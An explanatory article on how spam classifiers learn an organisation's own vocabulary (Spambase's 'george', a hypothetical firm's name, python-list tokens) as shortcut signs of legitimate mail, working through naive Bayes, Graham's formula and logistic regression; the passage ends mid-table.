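# Dataset-specific tokens as shortcut features: how a classifier learns that an organisation's own vocabulary signals legitimacy

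## What is a dataset-specific token, and when is it a shortcut?

Spambase is a corpus (a collection of texts for training or testing) of 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 are spam and 2,788 are legitimate email, or "ham". Four researchers at Hewlett-Packard Labs in Palo Alto, California, assembled it in June and July 1999 to study how well a program can separate the two. In the accompanying documentation, *SPAM E-mail Database*, Hopkins, Reeber and colleagues (1999) report a typical error of about 7% and note that the word "george" and the area code "650" indicate non-spam. They do so because the collectors took the ham from their own filed work and personal email. George Forman donated the data, and his telephone number in the documentation begins with 650.

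Outside that circle of correspondents, the two tokens don't indicate that mail is legitimate. A dentist in Lisbon gets plenty of legitimate mail that doesn't contain "george", but a program can't learn that from Spambase. In this corpus "george" is a dataset-specific token, meaning a token whose link to the label comes from how the texts were collected. Organisations produce many such tokens, including staff names, product names, telephone prefixes, project jargon and signature blocks. A program that learns to treat them as signs of legitimacy can score well on mail from the same collection but badly on everyone else's.

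### From messages to tokens

A text classifier is a program that takes a text and returns a label from a fixed set, here "spam" or "ham". Developers supply training data, which consists of messages that already have the right label, and a learning algorithm adjusts the classifier so that its answers match those labels as closely as possible. The classifier works from tokens, the units of text that it counts or reads, such as words, parts of words, numbers and header names.

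Spambase crudely defines a "word" as any unbroken string of letters and digits, so "650" counts as a word, and the laboratory's internet domain is split into "hpl", "hp" and "com". Each message becomes a row of 57 numbers, or features. Forty-eight of them give the percentage of the message's words that match a particular word, six do the same for characters such as "$" and "!", and three measure runs of capital letters. If a message of 200 words contains "george" twice, its "george" feature has a value of 1.

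The corpus contains word frequencies but not the original text. Fawcett explains in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, a paper from the same laboratories, that the contributors reduced their messages to this form to anonymise them. As a result, an outsider cannot look up the phrases in which "george" occurred. On average, "george" makes up 1.27% of the words in a ham message and 0.00%, to two decimals, of the words in a spam message. For "hp", the averages are 0.90% and 0.02%.

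A learning algorithm will use a difference of that size. In their statistics textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman fitted to Spambase a model that adds up one contribution from each feature to estimate the odds that a message is spam. Of the features they list as significant, "george" has by far the largest coefficient in either direction, and it remains the largest after division by its standard error. The features "hp", "edu", "re" and "1999" also point clearly towards ham. "Re" marks a reply, and since spam is seldom a reply, the feature would probably point towards ham in most people's mail. "1999" looks more like a trace of when the messages were collected. Telling these two cases apart requires some knowledge of how email works and how this corpus was put together, because the coefficients alone do not distinguish them.

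### Why a random split does not reveal the problem

Developers usually test a classifier on held-out data, which are examples from the same corpus that they didn't use for training. Hastie and colleagues picked 1,536 Spambase messages at random for testing and trained on the other 3,065. Their additive model misclassified a little over 5% of the test messages. A plain linear version misclassified 7.6%, close to the figure in the dataset's documentation.

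The random draw makes the training and test parts comparable, which is also why the test does not expose "george" as a shortcut. Shuffling the corpus puts about a third of the collectors' correspondence into the test part and leaves the rest for training. The same people write in both parts, sign with the same names and give the same telephone numbers. The rule "george means ham" therefore passes the test, and correctly so, because it holds in every part of Spambase that a random draw could produce.

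This also happens in a second model from the textbook, a classification tree, which sorts messages through a series of yes-or-no tests. A message with many dollar signs is likely to be labelled spam, unless "hp" also occurs often, in which case the tree labels it ham. The textbook explains that such a message is likely to be company business. Of the test messages, 22 met both conditions, and all 22 were ham. For Hewlett-Packard's mail, that is decent evidence for the rule. But at a firm whose staff never write "hp", a price quotation full of dollar signs would not get this exemption.

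The overall score is also a poor guide to how much a classifier depends on one token. Hastie and colleagues measured AUC, the probability that the model gives a random spam message a higher spam score than a random ham message (0.5 is chance). Their additive model reached 0.98, and removing "george", its most strongly weighted feature, lowered the AUC by less than 0.01. They present this as a warning about using AUC to measure what a single feature contributes. A filter that relies heavily on a colleague's first name can score almost the same on held-out data as one that ignores it. Perhaps "hp" and related tokens compensate when "george" is removed, though Hastie and colleagues do not test this.

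A developer wants to know the classifier's error rate in a population, meaning all the texts it will be used on, such as one firm's incoming mail. A random split of Spambase estimates the error rate only for more mail like that in the collectors' files. Any difference between the data a classifier was trained on and the data it is used on is a distribution shift. Measuring how much the shift from Palo Alto to Lisbon raises the error rate requires a cross-corpus test, which uses a corpus collected independently of the training corpus.

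Much of the research that uses Spambase has other aims. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's entry for *Spambase* (1999) lists 44 papers that cite the corpus. *A Fast Iterative Algorithm for High-dimensional Differential Network* (2019) looked for features whose relations to other features differ between spam and ham, and found "telnet", "technology", "labs" and "hp" among the most connected. It attributes the higher frequency of "telnet", "hp" and "technology" in the ham to the Hewlett-Packard donation, then concludes that these features can help researchers label emails, which is true for the emails in this corpus. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* (2025) used the corpus to compare methods for choosing which features a model should keep, and repeated the remark about "george" and "650". Keeping "george" does not hurt a method's results in such a comparison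 as long as the testing stays within Spambase.

### The definition of a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts by sorting decision rules according to how well they generalise. Most possible rules do not fit even the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same distribution. Shortcuts work on both but fail on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule still works. By this definition, a shortcut feature raises a model's score on an independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) test set, which is what a random split produces, but "fails in o.o.d. generalisation tests", where "o.o.d." means out-of-distribution.

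Their example is a small neural network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classifies new pictures with the same layout correctly. When the experimenters break the link between object and position, its accuracy falls to chance, because it had learned only position. At least three rules would have fitted the training pictures: shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Adding more pictures with the same layout would not distinguish between these rules. Similarly, the word "George" helps a classifier label the emails in Spambase, but may not help it label email from elsewhere.

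Geirhos and colleagues write about deep neural networks, but they describe a decision rule as something that any machine-learning algorithm implements, so their definition of a shortcut also applies to a filter that counts words. If taken literally, though, "fails in o.o.d. generalisation tests" would rule out nearly every feature, since one can almost always invent data on which a feature fails. They concede that the intended solution "is clearly in the eye of the beholder", and they ask that a good test have a well-defined intended solution. For a filter, that means specifying whose mail it is for. The working definition here is therefore that a shortcut feature predicts the label in the corpus but not in other populations where the classifier is meant to work. Similarly, the Spambase documentation describes "george" and "650" as useful for a personalised filter but a problem for a general-purpose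 one.

The history of the corpus determines whether a token is dataset-specific, but whether it is a shortcut depends on where the filter will run, so the same "george" can be a shortcut in one deployment and not in another. A token can also lose its predictive value even when the corpus was collected properly. Fawcett notes that "nigeria" was not a strong predictor of spam until a wave of money-transfer fraud made it one, and that few of the terms peculiar to an April 2003 campaign for "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards kept much predictive power after the campaign ended. Those words did indicate spam in many people's mail for a while, whereas "george" indicated ham only among people who wrote to George.

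### What a shortcut is not

Held-out data can expose overfitting, unlike reliance on a shortcut. Suppose that one spam message in the training set contains a misspelt street name, and the classifier learns that the misspelling means spam. The rule fits the training data but is useless on the test messages, so the held-out error is higher than the training error. Geirhos and colleagues make the same distinction: overfitting features work on the training set but fail on an i.i.d. test set, whereas shortcut features work on both. Collecting more data, the usual cure for overfitting, does not remove a shortcut either. With more messages from the same files, the misspelling would matter less, but the evidence that "george" signals legitimate mail would get stronger. Geirhos and colleagues say more generally that shortcut opportunities do not disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude.

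Label noise, where some training examples carry the wrong label, is also a different defect. A shortcut can form even when every label is correct. Every message that mentions "george" may be genuine ham, and correcting any that had been mislabelled as spam would have strengthened the association.

Leakage means that test examples, or near copies of them, are in the training data, so the classifier has already seen the answers. Leakage and shortcuts both inflate the held-out result, but deleting the copies fixes only leakage, because two messages with no sentence in common can still both come from the 650 area. *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, which introduced the Ling-Spam corpus, reports that the corpus's compilers left out duplicate spam messages that arrived on the same day. This was a sensible precaution against leakage, but it left a different weakness in place.

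### When the source gives away the label

Ling-Spam's 2,412 legitimate messages all come from the archives of the Linguist list, a moderated mailing list on linguistics, while its 481 spam messages were all received by the first author. A program that could recognise messages from a linguistics mailing list would therefore classify this corpus almost perfectly, even with no information about spam.

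The name for this condition is source-label confounding: the classes come from different sources, so that recognising the source is enough to predict the label. A source is wherever somebody collected a text, be it an organisation, a mailing list, a publisher or an archive. One can see the condition by counting messages by source and by label. For Spambase, the documentation's account of where each class came from gives this table:

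| Source | Spam | Ham |
|---|---:|---:|
| The postmaster, and individuals who had filed spam | 1,813 | 0 |
| The collectors' filed work and personal email | 0 | 2,788 |

Two cells of the table are empty because the data contains no spam from the collectors' working correspondence and no ham from the other files. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of an email being legitimate from the effect of its source. The confounding in Spambase is, if anything, milder than the table suggests. Some of the spam came from "our postmaster", so much of it had presumably also arrived at Hewlett-Packard, and the two classes may have shared a recipient organisation. But they had different correspondents, and "george" is a word that correspondents write.

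The problem can arise even when the cells are not completely empty. Geirhos and colleagues describe a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital system almost without error, for example from a metal marker in the image. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so the classifier could predict it reasonably well from the hospital alone.

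Text collections are prone to this because one class is much easier to obtain than the other. Fawcett observes that spam is easy to attract, and anyone may share it, but ham contains personal details that people want to keep private. Researchers have therefore either contributed their own mail in disguised form, as with Spambase, or used public mailing lists as a stand-in, as with Ling-Spam. Both methods tend to yield ham from a few sources and spam from elsewhere. The Ling-Spam paper acknowledges that its ham is more topic-specific than most people's mail, but notes that the list also carries job postings, software announcements and occasional quarrels, and that the corpus is adequate for preliminary conclusions until better corpora appear. Its compilers removed the most obvious mark of the source, the text that the list's server adds to each message, but left in the vocabulary of linguistics.

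The Spambase documentation gives two options for building a general-purpose filter: "blind" the indicators by hiding them from the classifier, or gather a very wide collection of ham. A wider collection divides the lower row of the table among so many sources that no single name or area code covers more than a small share of the ham, though it need not fill the empty cells. Blinding takes less work, but somebody has to know which tokens to hide. The documentation names two, and it leaves out "hp", "telnet" and "technology".

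## How does an organisation's name become evidence of legitimacy?

A learning algorithm can count words and arrive at the rule that mail containing "hp" is legitimate, without anyone writing that rule. Naive Bayes is the simplest algorithm that does this, and every step of it can be inspected. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* describes it as very popular in commercial and open-source filters, and notes that several different methods go by the name.

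### From counts to a weight

The odds that a message is spam are the probability that it is spam divided by the probability that it is ham. Odds of 4 to 1, for example, correspond to a probability of 0.8. Given the words in a message, Bayes' rule splits these odds into two ratios:

odds of spam, given the words = (P(words | spam) / P(words | ham)) × (P(spam) / P(ham))

Here P(words | spam) is the probability of finding those words in a spam message. The second ratio, the prior odds, measures how common spam is relative to ham before anyone looks at the words. If the two are equally common, it equals 1 and has no effect on the result.

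The first ratio is hard to estimate directly because almost no combination of words occurs twice. *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes the standard workaround, the "naive" assumption that words occur independently of one another within each class. This assumption turns the ratio into a product with one factor for each word.

The factors come from counts. If a word occurs in s of the S spam messages, the obvious estimate of its probability in spam is s/S. That breaks down for a word that never occurs in spam. Its estimate is 0, and one zero in a product cancels all the other evidence. The usual repair is add-one smoothing, which replaces s/S with (s + 1)/(S + 2), as if the corpus held one more spam message with the word and one more without it. The ham estimate is (h + 1)/(H + 2) in the same way. When the corpus has equal numbers of spam and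 ham, the denominators cancel:

factor for a word = (s + 1) / (h + 1)

log-odds weight of the word = ln((s + 1) / (h + 1))

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so each word adds a log-odds weight to a running total, positive if the word points towards spam and negative if it points towards ham. The formula uses only the two counts, so a word that is missing from the spam gets the same weight whether spammers have no use for it or the spam came from a different source.

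### A firm called Harlow

In a hypothetical example, a firm called Harlow trains a filter on 1,000 ham messages from its own files and 1,000 spam messages from elsewhere.

| Token | Ham messages containing it | Spam messages containing it | Multiplies the spam odds by | Log-odds weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "harlow" | 600 | 0 | 1/601 | −6.40 |
| "free" | 30 | 300 | 301/31, about 9.7 | +2.27 |
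| "click" | 50 | 400 | 401/51, about 7.9 | +2.06 |
| "offer" | 40 | 200 | 201/41, about 4.9 | +1.59 |

The words "free", "click" and "offer" are among the more suspicious in the corpus. A message containing all three has spam odds of about 374 to 1, a probability of 0.997, if we count only the words present. Adding the firm's name, "harlow", divides the odds by 601, to about 0.62 to 1. The probability falls to 0.38, so a filter that blocks anything above 0.5 lets the message through.

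Suppose a stranger writes to ask about a job offer and invites the reader to click on a link to her portfolio. Her message contains "click" and "offer", which give a probability of 0.97, so the filter blocks it. Her own employer's name doesn't lower the probability if it appears in none of the training messages, because the filter has no weight for it. Jurafsky and Martin describe ignoring such words as the usual practice. If she had mentioned Harlow by name, the probability would have been 0.06. Some strangers who write to Harlow will do that. But if another firm installs the filter, hardly any of its honest correspondents will mention Harlow, so words like "click" and "offer" can get their messages blocked too.

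The size of the weight on "harlow" is also somewhat suspect because, for a token that never occurs in spam, it depends heavily on the smoothing constant. If Harlow's developers add 0.1 to each count instead of 1, "harlow" divides the odds by 6,001, and the probability for the four-word message drops from 0.38 to 0.06. The other three weights hardly change. As with "george" in Spambase, more data of the same kind also increases the weight. With twice as many messages in the same proportions and a smoothing constant of 1, "harlow" would divide the odds by 1,201, while the factor for "free" would rise only from 9.7 to about 9.9.

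### Evidence from words that are missing

McCallum and Nigam's *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Text Classification* distinguishes two versions of naive Bayes. The multinomial version counts every occurrence of a word, while the Bernoulli version records only whether each word in the vocabulary is present. In the Bernoulli version, a missing word is also evidence: it multiplies the odds of spam by the smoothed share of spam without the word divided by the smoothed share of ham without it.

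For most words, absence barely changes the odds of spam. Cormack (2008), in *Email Spam Filtering*, gives the example of "money" occurring in 100 of 1,000 spam messages and 5 of 1,000 ham messages. Its presence gives odds of 20 to 1, but its absence gives 900 to 995, which is nearly even, so spam filters often ignore absences. An organisation's name is different because it is so common in the organisation's own mail. "Harlow" is missing from all 1,000 spam messages but only 400 ham messages, so its absence alone multiplies the spam odds by 1001/401, or about 2.5. If a short, harmless note contains none of the four tokens, the absence of "free", "click" and "offer" lowers its spam probability to 0.28, but the absence of "harlow" raises it back to 0.49.

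A Bernoulli filter counts the absence of each typical spam word in a message's favour, so it will not necessarily mislabel more legitimate mail (ham). *A Comparison of Event Models for Naive Bayes Anti-Spam E-Mail Filtering*, by Schneider, compares Bernoulli and multinomial filters on Ling-Spam, a corpus that combines messages from a linguistics mailing list with one researcher's spam. The Bernoulli filter correctly labelled 99.9% of the list's messages but only 88.6% of the spam, while the multinomial filter correctly labelled 99.3% and 96.5%. Schneider suggests that the corpus's specialised vocabulary and small share of spam may explain why the Bernoulli filter favoured ham. These results are for held-out Ling-Spam messages and do not measure how either filter performs on other people's mail.

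Cormack also works through a real counterpart to "harlow". He searched for the string "enron" in the message bodies of a public corpus of mail delivered to people at Enron, an American energy company. Spam made up 57% of all messages, 45% of those with "enron" in the body, and 77% of those without it. The absence of the name therefore multiplies the starting odds of spam by about 2.5, much as at Harlow. Its presence divides them by only about 1.6, making it far weaker evidence than "harlow", because the spam in this corpus was also addressed to people at Enron. Cormack's percentages imply that roughly half of the spam contained the name, against about 80% of the ham. "Harlow" is strong evidence mostly because it never appears in the spam, and it never appears there because Harlow's developers collected their spam from elsewhere.

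### Graham's scoring formula

The programmer Paul Graham built a well-known filter of this type for a web-based mail reader. As Graham (2002) explains in *A Plan for Spam*, it started from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 ham messages, and it used the whole text of each, including the headers. For every token, it gives a probability that a message containing the token is spam. Let b be the number of times the token occurs in the spam, g the number of times it occurs in the ham, and B and G the numbers of spam and ham messages. Then:

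p = min(1, b/B) / (min(1, 2g/G) + min(1, b/B))

The filter clips each result to between 0.01 and 0.99. It skips tokens for which 2g + b is less than 5 and gives tokens it has never seen a probability of 0.4. Graham found these numbers largely by trial and error. Doubling the ham count, g, makes all tokens look a little more innocent. He wanted this bias because losing a legitimate message is much worse for most people than receiving spam.

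To score a message, the filter picks the fifteen tokens whose probabilities lie furthest from 0.5 and combines them:

P(spam) = (p₁ × … × p₁₅) / (p₁ × … × p₁₅ + (1 − p₁) × … × (1 − p₁₅))

It treats the message as spam if the result is above 0.9. The formula is equivalent to naive Bayes with equal priors, since it amounts to multiplying the odds p/(1 − p) of the fifteen tokens. The two limits keep each token's log-odds weight between −4.6 and +4.6.

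Harlow's counts can go through the same formula, on the assumption that each token occurs once in each message that has it. "Free" gets 0.83, "click" 0.80 and "offer" 0.71, while "harlow" would get 0 but for the lower limit, which makes it 0.01. If no other tokens enter the calculation, the two methods agree on all three messages:

| Message contains | Naive Bayes with add-one smoothing | Graham's formula |
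|---|---:|---:|
| "free", "click", "offer" | 0.997 | 0.98 |
| the same three and "harlow" | 0.38 | 0.34 |
| "click", "offer" (the stranger) | 0.97 | 0.91 |

The stranger's message scores only just above Graham's threshold of 0.9. A single word that the filter had never seen would lower the score to 0.87 and let the message into the inbox, so the bias towards innocence also helps outsiders. The help is small, however, because it would take more than eleven unseen words to match the effect of one token at 0.01.

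Under this formula, any token that occurs three times in the ham and never in the spam gets the minimum of 0.01, so the name of an intern who signed three emails counts for as much as the name of the firm. With add-one smoothing, the intern's name would only divide the odds by 4. Graham's formula also responds more slowly to new spam. Under add-one smoothing, the first spam to contain "harlow" would halve the factor by which the token divides the odds, from 601 to about 300. Under Graham's formula, "harlow" would stay at the minimum until eleven of the 1,000 spam messages contained it.

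The filter scores a message using only the fifteen tokens whose probabilities are furthest from 0.5. Graham argues in *Better Bayesian Filtering* that a filter using every token would tend to miss long, rambling spams, and that spammers could easily fool it by padding a message with random text. But an in-house token at 0.01 is as far from 0.5 as any token can be, so it is among the first chosen. If a message contains twelve such tokens, only three others can affect its score, however many suspicious words it contains.

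Graham describes a spam that got through his filter. It happened to contain "perl", "python", "tcl", "scripting" and "morris", which each had a spam probability of 0.01 in his database because he works on programming languages and has a friend called Morris. He thinks the message would probably not have passed the filter of someone with other interests. Together the five tokens divide the odds of spam by 99 to the fifth power, or about 9.5 billion, when the filter treats them as independent evidence. At least four of them are not independent, because an advertisement that mentions Perl is quite likely to mention Python and scripting too.

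### One signature, counted three times

Tokens from the same source tend to occur together. Suppose that Harlow's mail program adds a signature block to outgoing messages, with the firm's name, street and telephone code, and that all three tokens occur in the same 600 ham messages and in no spam. The street and the code are then predictable from "harlow" and add no further information. Naive Bayes still gives each token the full weight of −6.40, so together they divide the odds of spam by 601³, or about 217 million. Adding the signature to the message with "free", "click" and "offer" reduces its odds of being spam from 374 to 1 to about 1.7 to a million.

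The same thing happens with text on any subject. *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers*, by Rennie, Shih and colleagues, describes a hypothetical classifier that sorts documents about Boston from those about San Francisco. "San" and "Francisco" nearly always occur together, so the classifier counts each mention of the city twice. A document that mentions Boston five times and San Francisco three times gets the label "San Francisco".

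The multinomial version also counts repeats, so if the name appears again in a disclaimer and in a quoted reply, each occurrence adds its weight. This overstates the evidence because a word that has occurred once in a document is much more likely to occur again. Rennie and colleagues found that a word of average frequency had about a 1 in 20,000 chance of occurring nine times in one real document, compared with about 1 in 10²¹ under the multinomial model. They recommend replacing each count f by log(1 + f), so that later occurrences add less. Jurafsky and Martin describe another remedy, which is to count each word at most once per document. Both remedies reduce the effect of repeating "harlow", but not the effect of the street and the telephone code.

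Double counting affects a filter's confidence more than its decisions, though it can harm both. Cormack notes that naive Bayes often puts messages on the right side of the threshold even when its probabilities are very inaccurate, and Schneider avoided cost-sensitive measures in his tests because he considered the probabilities unreliable. Double counting did affect decisions in SpamBayes, an open-source filter that began with Graham's formula, when it handled HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails. According to SpamBayes' *Background Reading*, tokens such as "font" and "table" were so highly correlated that they made HTML spam easy to catch but also counted against legitimate HTML messages. The developers got their best results by removing most of the HTML tokens. They also found that Graham's formula pushed nearly all scores close to 0 or 1, including the scores of messages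 it misclassified.

At Harlow, outsiders' emails are most at risk of being marked as spam in the Bernoulli version, where the missing signature also counts three times, once for each token. Together, the three absences multiply the odds of spam by about 15.6. The short, harmless note from earlier contains no suspicious words, but its spam probability is now 0.86 solely because its author does not work at Harlow and so did not use the signature.

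The opposite extreme is to treat all tokens as repeated readings of the same fact and average their log-odds weights instead of adding them. For the message with three suspicious words and the signature, the average is −2.2, which gives a spam probability of 0.10 instead of 1.7 in a million. But averaging undercounts evidence that is separate. Cormack compared the two methods on the Enron corpus, using the number of times "enron" occurred in the header and whether it occurred in the body, with estimates from just 18 messages. For messages with 10 to 19 occurrences in the header and none in the body, naive Bayes gave a spam probability of 0.90 and averaging gave 0.77. The true share of spam was 0.86, so naive Bayes was closer. With 20 to 30 in the header and none in the body, the figures were 0.21, 0.36 and 0.40, so averaging was closer. Neither method accounts for how much the tokens overlap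 in the data.

### Sharing the weight

Logistic regression has the same form as naive Bayes, a sum of one weight per token plus a constant, and Cormack shows that adding and averaging are both special cases of it. Naive Bayes computes each weight from that token's own counts, whereas logistic regression adjusts all the weights together until the model's probabilities fit the labels. As a result, correlated features don't "double count", as O'Connor (2020) puts it in *Logistic Regression Classifiers*.

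The update rule explains why. Training usually proceeds by gradient descent, which makes many small changes to the weights, each in the direction that reduces the error. *Logistic Regression*, a chapter from the same textbook as Jurafsky and Martin's account of naive Bayes, derives the change for a single message:

change in a token's weight = learning rate × (y − ŷ) × x

Here y is the correct label (1 for spam, 0 for ham), ŷ is the model's current probability of spam, and x is the token's value in the message, say 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the steps. If "harlow", the street and the telephone code always occur together, x is the same for all three. Their weights start at zero and receive identical changes, so they end up equal. Because ŷ depends on the sum of the weights, the error shrinks as that sum grows in magnitude, however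 it is divided among the tokens. If the total that fits the data is −6.4, each token ends up with about −2.1, whereas naive Bayes would give each one −6.4. Tokens that overlap only partly will get unequal shares.

With logistic regression, a message that contains "harlow" but not the rest of the signature gets only a third of the discount. If the weights of "free", "click" and "offer" stay the same, a message with those words and "harlow" scores 0.98 and is blocked, whereas naive Bayes scored it 0.38 and let it through. The full signature still gets the full discount. Logistic regression stops counting the same evidence three times, but it cannot detect that the evidence is about where the mail came from.

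The update rule also means that a token found only in ham never stops gaining influence. Every message with "harlow" has the label 0, and ŷ is always above 0, so each of these messages lowers the weight. The steps get smaller as ŷ approaches 0, but the best-fitting weight is minus infinity. Developers keep the weight finite with regularisation, which makes training minimise the sum of the prediction error and a penalty for large weights. The most common penalty is proportional to the sum of the squared weights. The weight on "harlow" then settles where lowering it further would increase the penalty by more than it reduced the prediction error.

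A squared penalty also encourages sharing. Suppose the signature needs a total weight of −6. If one token carries all of it, the sum of squares is 36, but if three tokens carry −2 each, it is 12. The penalty is therefore smaller when the weight is spread over many redundant tokens, and an organisation that repeats its name, address, job titles and disclaimers throughout its mail provides plenty of them. A penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights is 6 either way, so it does not encourage sharing among exact duplicates, and training may keep one token and set the others to zero. Someone reading the resulting weights could see a large one on "harlow" and none on the telephone code, or three modest ones that do not stand out, although both models treat mail with the complete signature the same way.

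### The same rule in a neural network

In each of the classifiers so far, one can read the effect of "harlow" from its weight. A neural text classifier has no such weight. It turns each token, or each part of a word, into a list of numbers, and several layers of calculation then mix these lists together. The last layer computes the spam score from the mixtures.

A small invented network shows the difference. One of its internal units adds up the signs of Harlow's signature to a maximum of 1, and the name, the street or the telephone code alone is enough to reach that maximum. The last layer multiplies the unit's value by −6 and adds the result to the log-odds of spam. If somebody deletes "harlow" from a message with the complete signature, the score does not change, because the street and the code keep the unit at 1. If "harlow" is the only sign in the message, deleting it raises the log-odds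 by 6. No single number therefore describes the token's effect, which is 0 in the first message and −6 in the second.

Real networks have thousands of such units or more, and the rule can be spread over many of them. A unit may respond to a style of greeting or the layout of a disclaimer as well as to names, and a name may matter in a signature but not in the middle of a sentence. A second training run may also produce a different arrangement. *Logistic Regression* points out that its error function has at most one minimum, which gradient descent will find from any starting point, but that the error function of a multi-layer network can have several. Two networks trained on Harlow's mail could therefore both learn to accept a suspicious message that carries the firm's signature, but store that rule in different units.

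## What happened when spam filters were trained on one organisation's mail?

Harlow is invented, but the developers of what became SpamBayes, an open-source filter that began with Graham's formula, ran into the same problem in August 2002. One of them, Tim Peters, set up the filter's first large test. For ham, he picked 20,000 messages at random from the archive of python-list, a mailing list about the programming language Python. For spam, he took nearly all of that year's messages from Bruce Guenter's large public archive of junk mail. Peters (2002), in *The first trustworthy &lt;wink&gt; GBayes results*, says that all the early attempts failed because some systematic difference between the two archives made telling ham from spam trivial.

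### Four accidental clues

Peters found four such differences. Mailman, the program that runs the list, had added its own headers to every ham message. It had also put the list's name in square brackets in every subject line. The spam headers were full of clues to Guenter's email addresses, which appeared nowhere in the ham headers. The fourth difference, invisible on the screen, was that each line in the spam files ended with the two characters that Windows uses, while each line in the ham files ended with the single character that Unix uses. This was a "killer clue" for the simplest classifiers he tried, which read short runs of characters instead of words.

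The line endings are unrelated to what anybody wrote and presumably depend on how each collector's computer stored the files. A classifier that relied on them could separate the two archives perfectly but would be useless on any mailbox where all the messages have the same line endings.

Peters converted all the line endings to the Unix form and made the classifier skip all the headers. He knew that headers contain good evidence about spam, but too many of the clues in this data worked for accidental reasons. He decided against writing code to remove only the accidental clues because the test would then have measured a mixture of the algorithm's ability and his own insight.

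### The test without headers

Peters divided the ham into five sets of 4,000 messages and the spam into five sets of 2,750. He trained the filter on one ham set and one spam set, then tested it on the other four pairs. The program used a very crude tokeniser that split the text at every space or line break, so "wrote" and "wrote:" counted as different tokens.

Across the four tests, the filter labelled about 0.7% of the ham as spam and missed between 5.2% and 5.6% of the spam, for a total of 110 errors on 16,000 ham messages and 592 on 11,000 spam messages. The 110 is an overcount, because some of those messages were spam that had reached the list and ended up in its archive. Peters opened some of the 110 and had not yet found a legitimate message. The ones he opened included a chain letter promising to turn $6 into $1,000, a stock tip, and an advertisement from a plastics exporter in Hong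 Kong.

Those mistakes in the labels are useful evidence. The chain letter came from the ham archive, so a classifier that did nothing except recognise the archive would have called it ham. The filter called it spam because it had also learned something about how spam is written. But it relied heavily on the list's own vocabulary too, as one can see from the tokens that most often ranked among the fifteen that decide a message's score:

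| Token | Times among the fifteen | Estimated probability of spam |
|---|---:|---:|
| "wrote:" | 8,060 | 0.01 |
| "Python" | 7,830 | 0.01 |
| "python" | 2,864 | 0.01 |
| "wrote" | 2,743 | 0.01 |
| ">>>" | 2,624 | 0.01 |
| "&lt;br&gt;" | 2,387 | 0.99 |
| "import" | 2,003 | 0.01 |
| "def" | 1,846 | 0.01 |
| "module" | 1,702 | 0.01 |

"Wrote:" usually introduces a quotation from an earlier message, so it would point towards ham in most people's mail, much as "re" does in Spambase. Most of the other ham tokens come from the list's subject. "Import" and "def" are Python commands, and ">>>" is the prompt where programmers type them, though it can also mark text that several people have quoted in turn. Peters remarked that a cleverer tokeniser would probably have thrown ">>>" away, and he advised letting the program find its own clues rather than trying to be clever by filtering some out. That is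 good advice for someone filtering python-list, but most of these tokens would hardly ever occur in a dentist's mail.

The strongest spam token, "&lt;br&gt;", also depended on the list. It marks a line break in HTML, and the filter treated it as a sign of spam because almost nobody on python-list sent HTML mail. If the dentist had installed this filter, an appointment reminder in HTML would have contained several tokens scored at 0.99 and probably no Python vocabulary to offset them. No one tested this. The four results agreed closely, which Peters called a good sign, but all five pairs of sets came from the same two archives, so the agreement shows only that the result did not depend on which random set he used.

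### Counting the headers

Ten days later, in *test sets?*, Peters (2002) tried header names as tokens and posted the counts. The header "X-Mailman-Version" occurred in 3,559 ham messages and 19 spam messages, so the spam archive did contain a little mailing-list traffic. "Newsgroups" occurred in 3,093 ham messages and no spam. Barry Warsaw, another developer, explained that "Newsgroups" and two similar headers come from Usenet, a network of discussion groups that fed messages into the list.

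Some headers, such as "Received", were harder to judge. Each mail server that handles a message adds a "Received" line, and 519 spam messages had exactly eight of these lines, while no ham message did. Peters expected the number of lines to be a good clue, because a spammer's mail may have to travel through more machines. But the number also depends on how many machines stand between the internet and the collector's mailbox. Each class had only one collector, so the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

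Peters first agreed to ignore anything that Mailman inserts, but then changed his mind. He wrote that he should "stop trying to out-think the flaws in the test data" and get better data. He had already needed Warsaw's help to recognise some of the accidental headers.

According to SpamBayes, the developers worked harder than most to extract information from message bodies because they had decided to skip headers. One of their first ideas, splitting web addresses into tokens, halved the share of spam that the filter missed. Later tests showed that either bodies or headers alone are enough for a very good classifier, but that using both works best.

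Some users then made the same mistake by training the filter on current spam and old ham. It quickly learned that a message with the year 2001 in its "Date" header was ham. The ham and spam may well have come from the same person's mailbox, with the same addresses and correspondents, but the difference in dates alone was enough for the filter to tell them apart. The rule doesn't help with new mail, because none of it carries the old year. SpamBayes advises users to take ham and spam from the same sources wherever possible, and otherwise to make sure that the tokeniser cannot pick up the accidental clues.

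### Ham from one place, spam from another

Researchers have often done what Peters did. Ling-Spam, the corpus that combines a linguistics mailing list with one researcher's spam, came out two years before his test. According to *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, its compilers ranked all the words by how much each one revealed about the label and let the filter use only those at the top of the list. Words peculiar to linguists would rank highly, along with words peculiar to spammers. Naive Bayes did best with 100 words, and a second method, which compares each message with the most similar ones in memory, did best with 50. The paper attributes the decline with longer lists to sparse data, but the same decline would also be likely if a few topic words nearly separated the two sources.

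The paper also suggests reading its results as a study of filters for unmoderated mailing lists. On that reading, much of the problem disappears, because an unmoderated linguistics list would receive both spam and messages about linguistics. The results are weaker evidence of how a filter would perform on ordinary mailboxes.

The collapse of Enron gave researchers a large supply of real business mail. *Spam Filtering with Naive Bayes* introduced Enron-Spam in 2006, a collection of six datasets that each pair the ham of one Enron employee with more recent spam. It was meant to be more realistic than earlier collections, and it keeps the messages of each class in order of arrival. Singh (2019), in *User-centered Spam Detection using Linear and Non-Linear Machine Learning Models*, gives the make-up of the six sets:

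| Set | Ham from mailbox | Ham dates | Spam from | Spam dates | Ham : spam |
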